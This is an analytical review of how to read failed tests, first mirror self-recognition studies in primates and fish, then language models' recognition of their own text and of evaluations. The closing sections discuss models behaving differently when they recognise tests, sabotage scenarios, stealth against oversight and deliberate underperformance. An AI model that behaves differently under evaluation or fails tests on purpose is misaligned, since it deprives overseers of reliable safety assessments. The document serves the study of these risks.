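Many explanations for failure lead to predictions that can be tested, and some of those predictions have failed. If animals overlook marks because they don't care about them, they should do better when they want to touch the marks. But marmosets did not use a mirror to find chocolate cream on their heads, and gibbons failed when Suddendorf and Collier-Baker marked them with cake icing, which they like. Capuchins trained to touch marks they could see on their bodies did not use a mirror to find marks on their faces. By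 contrast, changing the colour of the mark did affect how cleaner wrasse performed. Each failed prediction should make later explanations of the same kind less believable.

Sceptics can also make their hypothesis untestable. Anderson and Gallup discounted the implanted macaques because they could feel the implants, the trained ones because of their training, and several other species because nobody had replicated the results. Each objection is reasonable, but together they could exclude almost any monkey that passes. But Anderson and Gallup did name results that would count against their view, such as trained macaques solving Menzel's task.

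### Which hypothesis should be the default?

Experimenters usually assume that an animal lacks self-recognition until it passes a test. Significance testing encourages this, because researchers keep the hypothesis of no difference unless the result is significant. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich argued in 2015 that the choice of null hypothesis matters in research on animal minds.

Rajala and colleagues start from evolutionary continuity, the idea that mental abilities differ by degrees between related species. Someone who assumes continuity will expect macaques to share some of the chimpanzee's ability and will demand strong evidence that they do not. Two researchers with the same weak data could then reach opposite conclusions because each considers the other's view unproven.

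Bayes' theorem lets us weigh the evidence without assuming by default that macaques have or lack self-recognition. Chimpanzees' success raises the prior probability that macaques can recognise themselves, but gibbons' failures lower it. The ancestors of gibbons separated from those of the great apes 16 to 18 million years ago, and from those of macaques about 29 million years ago. If the common ancestor of macaques and apes could recognise itself, gibbons should have inherited the ability too, unless they lost it. Yet gibbons have failed repeatedly, including four that had an extra 400 hours with a mirror before a mark test.

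Someone responsible for the welfare of monkeys may decide to treat them as self-aware because wrongly denying self-awareness would be worse than wrongly assuming it. That can be a good reason for caution, but it does not make self-awareness more probable.

### De Waal's gradualist view

Frans de Waal thought that sorting species by whether they pass or fail the mark test hides too much. On his gradualist view, animals understand mirrors to different degrees, and the test picks out only one point on the scale.

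Capuchins fail the mark test but do not treat a reflection exactly as they treat another monkey. Ahmad and colleagues cite a study in which capuchins were friendlier and less anxious towards their reflections than towards a real stranger. Capuchins can also distinguish a live video of themselves from one delayed by a second. De Waal similarly told Science News, in *Monkey in the mirror*, that the implanted macaques recognised their reflections as special, although this did not establish that they had a concept of self.

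Anderson and Gallup reply that an animal can tell a reflection from a real companion without recognising itself, because it may still take the reflection for an odd stranger. This is a good objection to calling the capuchins' behaviour self-recognition, but it does little to weaken the gradualist view, since de Waal did not claim that the capuchins had reached the same level as apes.

On his view, a failed mark test can be good evidence that an animal falls short of one level of understanding, but it provides little evidence about the levels below. Researchers can learn more by recording whether the animal threatens the reflection, tests its movements, looks behind itself or uses the mirror to find food.

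### When to believe a failure

A large recent study of wild chacma baboons in Namibia shows why good controls for motivation are not enough. Ahmad and colleagues put up mirrors near water and shone a harmless laser on the baboons. When the spot was on a hand or foot, the baboons touched it in 64% of 123 tests. When it was on the face, they touched it in only one of 135 tests on 51 animals while looking in the mirror, and in one of 103 tests while not facing a mirror.

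If the single touch at the mirror was due to chance, the data rule out a pass rate above about 6% under these conditions. The baboons' responses to the visible spots also show that they were interested in the laser. But in half of the mirror tests, the camera had recorded the baboon in front of the mirror for 15 minutes or less, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees needed days. Wild chimpanzees that had access to a large mirror over three years showed no self-recognition either, so it is unclear whether even a capable species would pass in the wild.

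In Science News' *Wild baboons don't recognize themselves in a mirror*, Masanori Kohda points out that the laser spot does not follow the animal's movements, so a baboon may not see it as a mark on its face. Ahmad and colleagues also did not check whether the spot was visible in the mirror from every angle.

A null result deserves more belief the more of the following conditions it meets.

| Condition | Untrained macaques | Wild baboons |
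|---|---|---|
| A comparable species passes the same test | Chimpanzees passed in 1970 | No: wild chimpanzees also showed no self-recognition at a mirror |
| The animals investigate marks they can see directly | Yes | Yes, in 64% of tests |
| They have had enough time with a mirror | Yes, up to several years | Probably not |
| They still fail when researchers change the procedure | Mostly, though the implant results are disputed | Only one procedure so far |
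| They behave as if the reflection were another animal | Yes, when a familiar mirror moves or returns | Sometimes, though they may understand other reflections |

The conditions also need to be met at the same time. Interest in a visible mark, for example, helps little if the animal has not had time to learn what a mirror does. The sample should also include animals of different ages and backgrounds. In the largest study of chimpanzees, only one of 46 animals aged two to six showed self-recognition. At that rate, there is about an 80% chance that all ten animals in a sample of young chimpanzees would fail, even though the species is capable of self-recognition. Chimpanzees that researchers had raised in isolation also failed.

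Macaques come closest to meeting all the conditions. Their failures are good evidence that they do not ordinarily come to recognise themselves just by living with a mirror. Chang's results prevent us from concluding that macaques could never learn to.

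## Do language models fail to recognise their own text, or decline to claim it?

Macaques failed the mirror test under almost every procedure researchers tried. Language models recognise their own writing well under some procedures and badly under others, so a failure may depend on how researchers asked. A model that answers "no" to "Did you write this?" may be unable to tell, or it may tend not to claim any text.

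### Two conflicting studies from 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found some self-recognition. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model and asked which was its own. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its own from those of the other two models. When the researchers showed one summary at a time and asked whether the model had written it, GPT-4 very rarely said yes, even to its own summaries, while the other two tended to say yes.

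Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. Each model wrote "security questions" to help it pick out its own answer later. One question asked for an invented entity with three unique powers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then had to identify its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

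When asked to identify its own answer, Claude 3 Opus chose it over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The models seemed to pick the best answer, whichever model had written it. The pattern barely changed when the researchers instead asked the models which answer they preferred.

A model that could not tell the answers apart would score 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 30%, which is not a null result in the usual sense, because it means the model could distinguish the answers but tended to take the wrong one as its own.

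Differences between the tasks could explain the disagreement. People wrote some of the summaries in the first study, whereas every answer in the second came from a language model. GPT-4 was also the strongest of the three models in the first study, so it could often have identified its own summary by choosing the better one.

### Ten models and two thousand texts

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models on two sets of 1,000 texts, one with about 100 words per text and the other with about 500. Each model had written 100 texts in each set. Every model had to say whether it had written each text and, in a separate task, pick its author from a list of the ten models.

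Because only a tenth of the texts were its own, a model could get 90% on the yes/no task by always answering no. Average accuracy was lower than that, at 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. When asked to name the author, the models were right 10 to 11% of the time, and random guessing would get 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts.

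The naming task requires a model to know its own name as well as recognise its own text. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as the name of a model that did not exist yet. When asked "Who are you?", nine of the models always gave the right model family, but GLM-4.5 called itself Claude half the time.

Bai and colleagues attribute the failures to fundamental limits of the models, partly because accuracy hardly improved when they told the models which ten candidates might have written the text. But this hint only reduces uncertainty about the candidates, and gives a cautious model no reason to claim more texts.

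Four models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, almost never claimed a text as their own. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". We would expect such a remark from a model that declines to claim text, but one remark does not show that caution caused all of GPT-5's denials. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models to suppress self-recognition.

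### Discriminability and response bias

Accuracy depends on both response bias and discriminability, which psychologists measure separately. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a subject tells two kinds of item apart.

Suppose a model says yes to 5% of its own texts and 1% of other authors' texts. If a tenth of the texts are its own, its accuracy is:

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.896

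The model's accuracy is 89.6%, slightly lower than if it always answered no. Yet it is five times as likely to claim a text it wrote as one it didn't.

To calculate d′, we assume that each text gives the model some amount of evidence that the text is its own. This amount follows one normal, bell-shaped curve for the model's own texts and another for other texts. The two curves have the same width, but the one for the model's own texts is centred higher. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′.

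The model says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. If 1% of other authors' texts pass it, the threshold is 2.326 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. If 5% of the model's own texts pass it, the threshold is 1.645 above the centre of theirs. The distance between the two centres is therefore:

d′ = 2.326 − 1.645 = 0.68

If the model instead sees one of its own texts beside someone else's and has to choose, the threshold no longer matters, because the model can pick the text with stronger evidence of being its own. Its chance of being right is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. For this model, that chance is about 68.5%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Davidson and colleagues used the same kind of statistical model to compare scores from choices among two, three and five answers.

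The 90% benchmark is also very hard to beat when so few of the texts are the model's own. A model with a d′ of 1 would be right 76% of the time when choosing between two texts, but would reach only 90.1% on the yes/no task, even with the best possible threshold.

Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's authorship claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. These scores depend on response bias too. The model in the example would get an F1 of 9%, while a model that claimed every text would get 18%.

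Researchers can estimate d′ only imprecisely when a model rarely says yes. With 100 texts of its own and 900 by others, as in each of Bai's sets, the model in the example would make five correct claims and nine false ones. A rough 95% confidence interval for d′ would run from 0.2 to 1.2, equivalent to between 56% and 79% correct in a choice between two texts.

### Which of the ten models could this explain?

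The four models that almost never said yes may have been reluctant to claim their own writing or unable to distinguish it at all, so their yes/no answers are very weak evidence either way.

A reluctance to claim text cannot explain the results of the models that freely claimed other authors' texts. GLM said yes to nearly half of all the texts, and Claude Sonnet 4 also claimed many it had not written. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly said yes to the longer texts. The model with the lowest accuracy on that set, 11.4%, must have claimed at least 87% of the texts by others.

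A strong bias towards answering yes can hide a model's ability to tell its own text from others', just as a bias towards no can. But a model that says yes about half the time can easily claim its own texts more often than others, so GLM's failure is harder to explain by response bias. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure partly to GLM often mistaking itself for Claude. It associated Claude with good writing and claimed texts largely based on their quality.

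### The same models with one text and with two

Giving the same models both kinds of question is a better test of the reluctance explanation. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 models and four kinds of text: summaries, conversation, answers to safety-related questions, and code. Its yes/no test gave equal weight to a model's own texts and to texts by others, so a model that always said no would score 50%.

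They also estimated how well each model would do against text from an equally strong model, using ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The last column of the table is the yes/no score we would expect if the model discriminated equally well in both tests and had no response bias. This score is Φ(d′/2), with d′ taken from the two-text score.

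| Model | Choosing between two texts | Yes or no to one text | Expected yes/no score without response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% | 52% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% | 51% |

With only yes/no questions, an experimenter would have concluded that Qwen and Gemini could barely recognise their own text, but both were right at least three times in four when they had to choose. DeepSeek was close to chance in both tests. Models closely related to Qwen and DeepSeek were among the four that almost never said yes in Bai's study. Reluctance to claim the text plausibly explains Qwen's denials, but it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek did no better when it had to choose.

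Response bias may not account for the whole gap in Qwen and Gemini. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that a model shown two texts can compare them and pick out the stylistic features that distinguish them. If so, the model really is less able to tell its own text from others' when it sees only one. The yes/no scores do not settle this, because a model that always says no and a model that guesses both get 50%.

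Scoring a model's output probabilities instead of its answers can help distinguish a failure to recognise text from a reluctance to claim it. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed a small Meta chat model one text at a time and checked whether it gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's. This removes the effect of any constant bias towards either answer, while the model still sees only one text at a time. The model did better than chance on three of four datasets, scoring 57 to 66%, and got an inconclusive 52% on the fourth. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

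### Success through quality and length

A model can also pass without recognising its own writing. St. Amand and colleagues, like Davidson and colleagues, found that models prefer higher-quality text. Models scored almost perfectly against much weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. When choosing between two texts, models that more often picked their own as the better one also tended to be more accurate at saying which was theirs.

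Text quality does not seem to fully explain the results of the two-text test. When the other text came from a model with an equal Arena rating, 17 of 23 model configurations still identified their own text reliably more often than chance. But Arena ratings reflect people's preferences, so a model that rates its own style higher than people do could pick its own text as the better one without any information about who wrote it.

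Length is another possible cue. In three of the four datasets that Ackerman and Panickssery used, the model's texts were longer than the human ones, and the model relied on the difference. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model largely lost its ability to tell its own writing from other chat models'. It could still tell its writing from human text, though mostly less accurately. In the fourth dataset, the human texts were longer, and trimming improved the model's accuracy because length had been misleading it.

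Length can be a legitimate cue for a model to use in recognising its own text. The base version of the same model, without chat training, also relied on length in two of the datasets but attributed the longer text to someone else. The chat version may have correctly attributed the longer text to itself because its training had given it information about its own habits. A model that can use the fact that it writes long summaries has a modest self-model. Length is a confound in a test of whether a model recognises its writing style, but not in a test of whether it has any usable information about its output.

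Davidson and colleagues found that accuracy exceeded 90% on some security questions, often because a model's answer had a distinctive opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. Such cues can make an answer easy to pick out without showing that the model would recognise its ordinary prose.

### Do the texts differ enough?

A model's failure to recognise its own writing is informative only if that writing differs from other models' writing. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of five model families had written a text of 90 to 220 words (*Who's Behind the Text?*). Several were right more than 99% of the time on the kinds of text and model versions they had been trained on, compared with 20% for guessing. On new kinds of text from newer model versions, the best classifier was right 74% of the time.

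The families have different styles, so Bai's texts probably contained enough information for the models to do better than chance. But the classifiers learned from about 150,000 labelled examples, which a chat model does not get before the test. The classifiers also only had to identify the family, whereas Bai's models had to tell apart three GPT models.

Training can make a model much better at picking out its own text. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs drawn from 500 articles, and both then exceeded 90% accuracy. As with the macaques, the training may have revealed an existing ability or created a new one.

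Another result from St. Amand and colleagues counts against assuming that the capacity was already there. They trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 20B, to claim text by a Qwen model as its own, and what it learned carried over to other versions of the test. To learn to claim another author's style, a model must be able to tell the styles apart, but it doesn't need to know beforehand which one is its own.

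### Information that does not reach the answer

A model may have information about authorship that its answers don't show. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested three models, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models' average accuracy on yes/no questions about authorship was between 39 and 49%. However, their internal activations for their own texts formed a separate group from those for other texts.

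The researchers learned from labelled examples which activation patterns were typical of each source. They used these patterns to decide who had written a new text, then edited the model's activations so that it would give the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88% in the three models.

These results show that the models contained the information, but the researchers' procedure made the decision and the edit pushed the model to report it. A network that processes style will probably represent differences between many authors, and in one of the models the activations also separated human text from ChatGPT's. The information counts as part of a self-model only if the model itself can use it.

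G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, provide better evidence of use. They measured how uncertain five chat models were about the next word while reading various responses. Each was less uncertain when reading its own responses than any other model's. A base version of one of them showed almost no difference. Nobody asked the models who had written the text, so reluctance to claim authorship could not have affected the result.

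A model may be less uncertain because its own responses are made of words it finds likely. G. and Lindsey interpret the lower uncertainty as implicit recognition, but it could also be a form of familiarity. They found that models could explicitly report when someone else had written the start of their response, and that these reports relied on a different mechanism. A model could therefore fail at one kind of recognition and succeed at the other.

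### What counts as the model's own text?

A model may also answer "no" because of how it interprets the word "you". In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger Meta model, whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. The model readily claimed its own summaries, giving a probability of 85 to 88% that it had written them, compared with close to zero for human ones. It gave a similarly high probability for summaries by its base version, which it had not written.

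The same model also wrote summaries while playing characters, including a librarian and a pirate. Back in its usual role as an assistant, it gave a probability of 89% that it had written the librarian's summaries but only 5% for the pirate's. Denying the pirate's text was wrong if "you" in the test question means the network, but reasonable if it means the assistant that normally answers questions. A researcher would have to settle which meaning the test uses before counting these answers as failures.

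Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, avoided the question of style by using the same neutral text throughout. A chat program labels each message as coming from the assistant, the user or the system, which supplies background instructions. The researchers placed the text under each label in turn, compared the model's activations, and asked the model who had written the message.

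In 13 of 25 openly available models, the activations set the assistant's message apart from the other two. Li and colleagues call this internal mark a "self-index". Only seven of the 13 models also recognised the message as their own when asked, and no model did so without the mark. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the chance that all seven had the mark would be 0.4%.

The researchers tested whether the mark causes recognition by editing it in six of the seven models. When they replaced the assistant's mark with the values for a user's message, the models almost completely stopped claiming the text. When they gave a user's message the assistant's mark, the models became more likely to claim it, though the size of the effect varied widely. The edits had little effect on the models' answers to questions about the message's content or about arithmetic.

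Because the researchers supplied the text, these experiments test whether a model keeps track of its role in a conversation, not whether it recognises its own writing. Surface cues also affect the results. The program that formats conversations for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues removed the block, the probability that the model would claim its message fell from 79% to 10%. When they let the model reason before answering, it still claimed 63% of its messages.

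Six models had the mark but did not recognise their own messages, so their null results do not show that they lacked information about their own role. The other 12 neither had the mark nor recognised their messages. Their failures are better evidence that they do not keep track of which messages are theirs, although three of them would count as having the mark if it could appear less consistently.

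## What does a chance score on a situational-awareness test show?

A model that recognises its own text may still be unable to tell whether it is helping a customer or taking a test. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness and treat it as part of situational awareness. In 2024, leading models scored close to chance when asked to make this distinction. By 2026, all 12 models in a larger study scored well above chance. Models improved in between, but some of the 2024 models could already make the distinction when the question was clearer.

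### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to measure seven components of situational awareness. In one of its tasks, a model reads a text and answers a yes/no question about whether it would normally see such a text in testing or in real use. Half of the 400 texts are messages that people sent to ChatGPT, and half come from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to test models. One version of the question asks whether the model's answer would probably feed into an evaluation of its capabilities.

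Guessing would give 50%. Most models scored around that or lower, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest at the time. With 400 questions, a model that guesses will usually score between 45% and 55%, so a model with a large ability would be unlikely to score this low through bad luck.

A few of the more advanced models did much better when the prompt included a long explanation of how testing differs from real use. Perhaps they already had the ability and only needed to understand the question. But the explanation also gave them some knowledge of how companies test and release models, which is itself part of situational awareness.

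### What happened when the question changed

A later reanalysis examined the reasoning GPT-4o mini wrote before answering and found that the model often misread the question. When asked whether the text suggested that it was not yet interacting with real users, GPT-4o mini instead considered whether a person or an AI had written the text. Another question asked whether developers would probably find out about a mistake in its answer, and the model speculated about how a system for recording mistakes might work.

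The task's scoring was also flawed because "yes" always meant that the text came from a test. As in self-recognition tests, a strong bias toward answering "yes" or "no" could hide a model's ability to tell the two kinds of text apart.

The reanalysis replaced the varied questions with a direct one, which asked whether the text was an evaluation prompt rather than a deployment prompt (one from real use). The order of the two terms varied at random, so "yes" no longer always meant "evaluation". On this question, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat chance, but their predecessors still did not.

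These four models could therefore classify the texts, although the original task had not shown it. But the direct question does not mention the model. A model could sort texts into two kinds without connecting either kind to its own situation, much as a person could learn to recognise exam questions without realising they were sitting an exam. If that connection is part of situational awareness, the new wording removed the obstacles but also stopped testing part of the capacity.

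In a third version, the model had to depart from its usual behaviour, instead of giving an answer, depending on which kind of text it had received. In one variant it had to reply in an unexpected language, and in another with only a fixed phrase. As a baseline, the same models got similar instructions that depended on an imaginary coin flip.

| Model | Beat chance on the direct question | Beat its baseline by changing language | Beat its baseline with the fixed phrase |
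|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | No |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version | No | No | Yes |

An experimenter who used only the direct question would have concluded that GPT-4o had the ability and Claude 3 Sonnet lacked it, but the behavioural tasks alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o's failure to change language may be weak evidence about what it recognised, because this task is especially hard for models that strongly tend to continue in the language of the prompt. Claude 3 Sonnet's success is stronger evidence, because the model needed some information about the text to beat its baseline.

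### Smaller models and harder questions

The older models' failures on the direct question are also inconclusive, because a weaker model may have trouble with a question that a stronger one can handle. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this idea on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each of four abilities in two ways, one of which made more demands unrelated to the ability.

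One of the four abilities was grammar, where models did worse when asked a question than when the researchers compared probabilities. The gap between the two methods tended to be larger in smaller models. This relationship was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, though one family of models, Pythia, mostly did not show it.

Hu and Frank found a similar pattern when they tested one model at ten points during its training. The less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier. None of their models had chat training, and all are now old, so we can infer little about current systems from the sizes of the gaps. The pattern is still a reason for caution when a small model fails a test that a large one passes.

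Newer models also do better on questions like those in the dataset. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the dataset to test 18 models, up to GPT-5, and compared them with 36 people on a smaller set of questions. The median model beat the human groups at only one of the abilities compared, which was judging whether a text came from testing, real use or another stage of a model's lifecycle.

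### Twelve newer models

The best recent evidence comes from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). *EvalDetectBench* used 746 transcripts of whole conversations or coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about where the transcript came from. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

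The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen evaluation transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real-use transcript, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose three evaluation transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real-use transcripts score 0.6 and 0.2. The evaluation transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of an evaluation transcript with a real-use one, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding 0.1 to every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A general leaning towards "evaluation" therefore does not affect the result, as long as it raises both kinds of score equally.

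The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. On the same assumptions as for self-recognition, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), so this range corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 to 1.7. Scores rose from older to newer models at each company, from 0.76 to 0.89 at Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 at Google. Four openly available models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

These scores depended partly on which questions the researchers asked. An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set for each model from a list of 20 questions. With the fixed set, some models' AUROC was up to 0.08 lower, while GPT-5.4 scored about the same with either set.

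A loss of 0.08 would not have made any of these 12 models look incapable. But a weaker model whose best score was 0.60 would fall to 0.52, which a study of this size could not distinguish from guessing.

Single questions could be far more misleading. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but it labelled more than 89% of the same transcripts correctly when asked about their origin. Researchers who asked only about motivation would have recorded a clear failure. Yet both benchmarks consist of realistic work, one of them in software, so a model could reasonably treat the motivation as practical while recognising the source.

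### Which model wrote the transcript?

A transcript of real use contains text by a model as well as by a user, and Li and colleagues found that the model's style affects the result. They had six models judge real-use transcripts written by each of the six, and every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the least like evaluations. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. It should have explained none, because all of the transcripts came from real use.

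This confound can hide an ability or create the appearance of one. Suppose a test compares a Claude model's own evaluation transcripts with real-use transcripts written by GPT models. Claude's style makes the evaluation transcripts look like real use, and GPT's style makes the real-use transcripts look more like tests, so style makes the right answer harder to find. If Claude had written the real-use transcripts and GPT models the evaluation transcripts, style would make it easier. The confound can also change which model appears more capable.

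Replacing the last few messages with text by the model being tested did not solve the problem, because the original transcript's author still explained 8 to 11% of the variation. Li and colleagues recommend using real-use transcripts from the same family of models as the judge, and they offer a statistical correction when none are available.

### Chance scores on realistic tests

A model will also score at chance if the tests look just like real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, wanted this result. They needed simulations realistic enough to show how models behave when nobody is testing them.

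The researchers recorded real sessions in which the institute's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and then had another model simulate sessions with the same tasks. Three Claude models saw a real session beside a simulated one and had to pick which one was the evaluation. Most did worse than chance. The best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The same models did much better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, often explaining that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions. This result is a positive control because it shows that the models understood the question and could answer in the required format. Their near-chance scores on ordinary tasks are therefore better evidence that the simulations contained few clues than that the models lacked the ability.

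The authorship confound may have affected these scores too, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real sessions, while each judge wrote the simulated sessions it evaluated. But style alone doesn't easily explain the difference in scores between ordinary and sabotage tasks, since the same models wrote the sessions for both.

### Ability and inclination

In all of these tests, researchers ask the model whether it is looking at an evaluation. Companies also want to know whether a model thinks about this without being asked. A model may be able to recognise a test but not be inclined to consider whether it is seeing one, just as someone who can tell a wig from real hair may not think about it when meeting a stranger.

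The usual way to measure inclination is to search a model's answers and written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Souly and colleagues did this in their sabotage scenarios:

| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning | Mentioned a possible test, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Early Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.7% | 17.1% |

The early Opus model made such remarks about half as often as Sonnet. But when asked, it was slightly better at distinguishing the scenarios from real use, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some comparisons, so its fewer remarks did not reflect less ability to tell them apart.

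GPT-5 made no such remarks. But the researchers could not read its reasoning, and it wrote little while using its tools, so they had little text to search.

A model's remarks about being tested give only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. If a model recognises 80% of tests but mentions this in a tenth of those cases, it will comment on 8% of tests. The bound holds only if the remarks reflect real recognition, but some models also raise the possibility that they are being tested during ordinary use.

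The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) deals with the last problem by comparing the rate of remarks in evaluations with the rate in real use. The new model, Beam, had similar rates in both, except in a test of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Its developers note that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of test recognition inside six openly available models. In every model, they found an activation pattern that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of test recognition. The prompts with the most test-like activations were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark about being tested.

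Even if a pattern in a model's activations separates two kinds of prompt, the model may not use it to recognise tests, because the prompts also differed in subject and style. Heidari and colleagues found some evidence that models do use it. When they pushed the activations towards the test side of the pattern, several models made more remarks about being tested. This makes a model's silence about being tested weaker evidence that it was unaware, but it does not show that the silent models knew they were being tested.

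*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating evaluation awareness as several partly related phenomena instead of one property that a model has or lacks. The results fit this view, since models can differ in how well they classify texts, how they change their behaviour, what they mention and what their activations contain. A null result on one of these measures therefore does not imply a null result on the others.

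### Using failure to rule out risk

A false negative in an animal study leads people to underestimate the animal, but in AI safety it may lead a company to release a dangerous model. Developers use a model's failure on a test as evidence that it lacks the abilities it would need to cause harm.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this kind of argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They argued that to cause severe harm by secretly sabotaging code, research or an organisation's decisions, a model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth, meaning the ability to get around human oversight as well as the best people could. They designed 11 tests of whether a model can reason about itself, its environment and its deployment, and five tests of stealth. None of the leading models they tested showed a concerning level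 of either ability.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reached the same conclusion six months later. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 situational-awareness challenges, and Google judged that it had not reached the level of concern. Unlike a chance score on a yes/no test, this partial success shows that the model could do some of what the tasks require, so the argument depends on whether it was truly unable to solve the other eight.

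What a chance score shows depends on elicitation, the prompting, examples or training that researchers use to bring out a model's best performance. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says that it tries to give models suitable tools and enough computing power during tests, but warns that other people may put much more effort into elicitation than the company does when assessing risk. Anthropic also acknowledged limits to its elicitation in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025). It used tests of its models' ability to carry out sabotage to argue that they were weak at complex deception, but said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation.

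Google called its approach to this risk exploratory and had not tied the results to explicit rules about acceptable risk. By April 2026, its framework included a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, which the company tracks because significant risks might appear before the most serious ones. If a model has reached none of the framework's levels, Google treats the risk of releasing it as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities to contribute much to serious harm.

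Recognising tests is a narrower ability than the one those 11 tasks measure, but Google's models have clearly improved at it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87. If situational awareness keeps improving, the argument will increasingly depend on the tests of stealth. It can still hold, since it requires only one of the two abilities to be missing.

### When the model can recognise the test

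Recognising a test can change how a model behaves in it. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models typically behave more safely when they recognise a scenario as an evaluation, though recognition sometimes leads them to misbehave. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of their four models, but acknowledge that this result is harder to interpret because the models can recognise the scenarios. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made the results seem unreliable.

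A model that can recognise a test might deliberately underperform on it. Li and colleagues point out that they and earlier researchers assumed models would answer such tests honestly, but had not checked this.

Failure on a situational-awareness test is hard to interpret because the ability being tested would also let a model fail on purpose. Suppose that a capable model making an honest attempt would pass 90% of the time, and that an incapable one always fails. One failure then lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 0.5 to 0.09. If there is also a 30% chance that a capable model would fail on purpose, the same failure lowers the probability only to 0.27. Further failures could never bring it below 0.23, because a model that fails on purpose would do so on every attempt.

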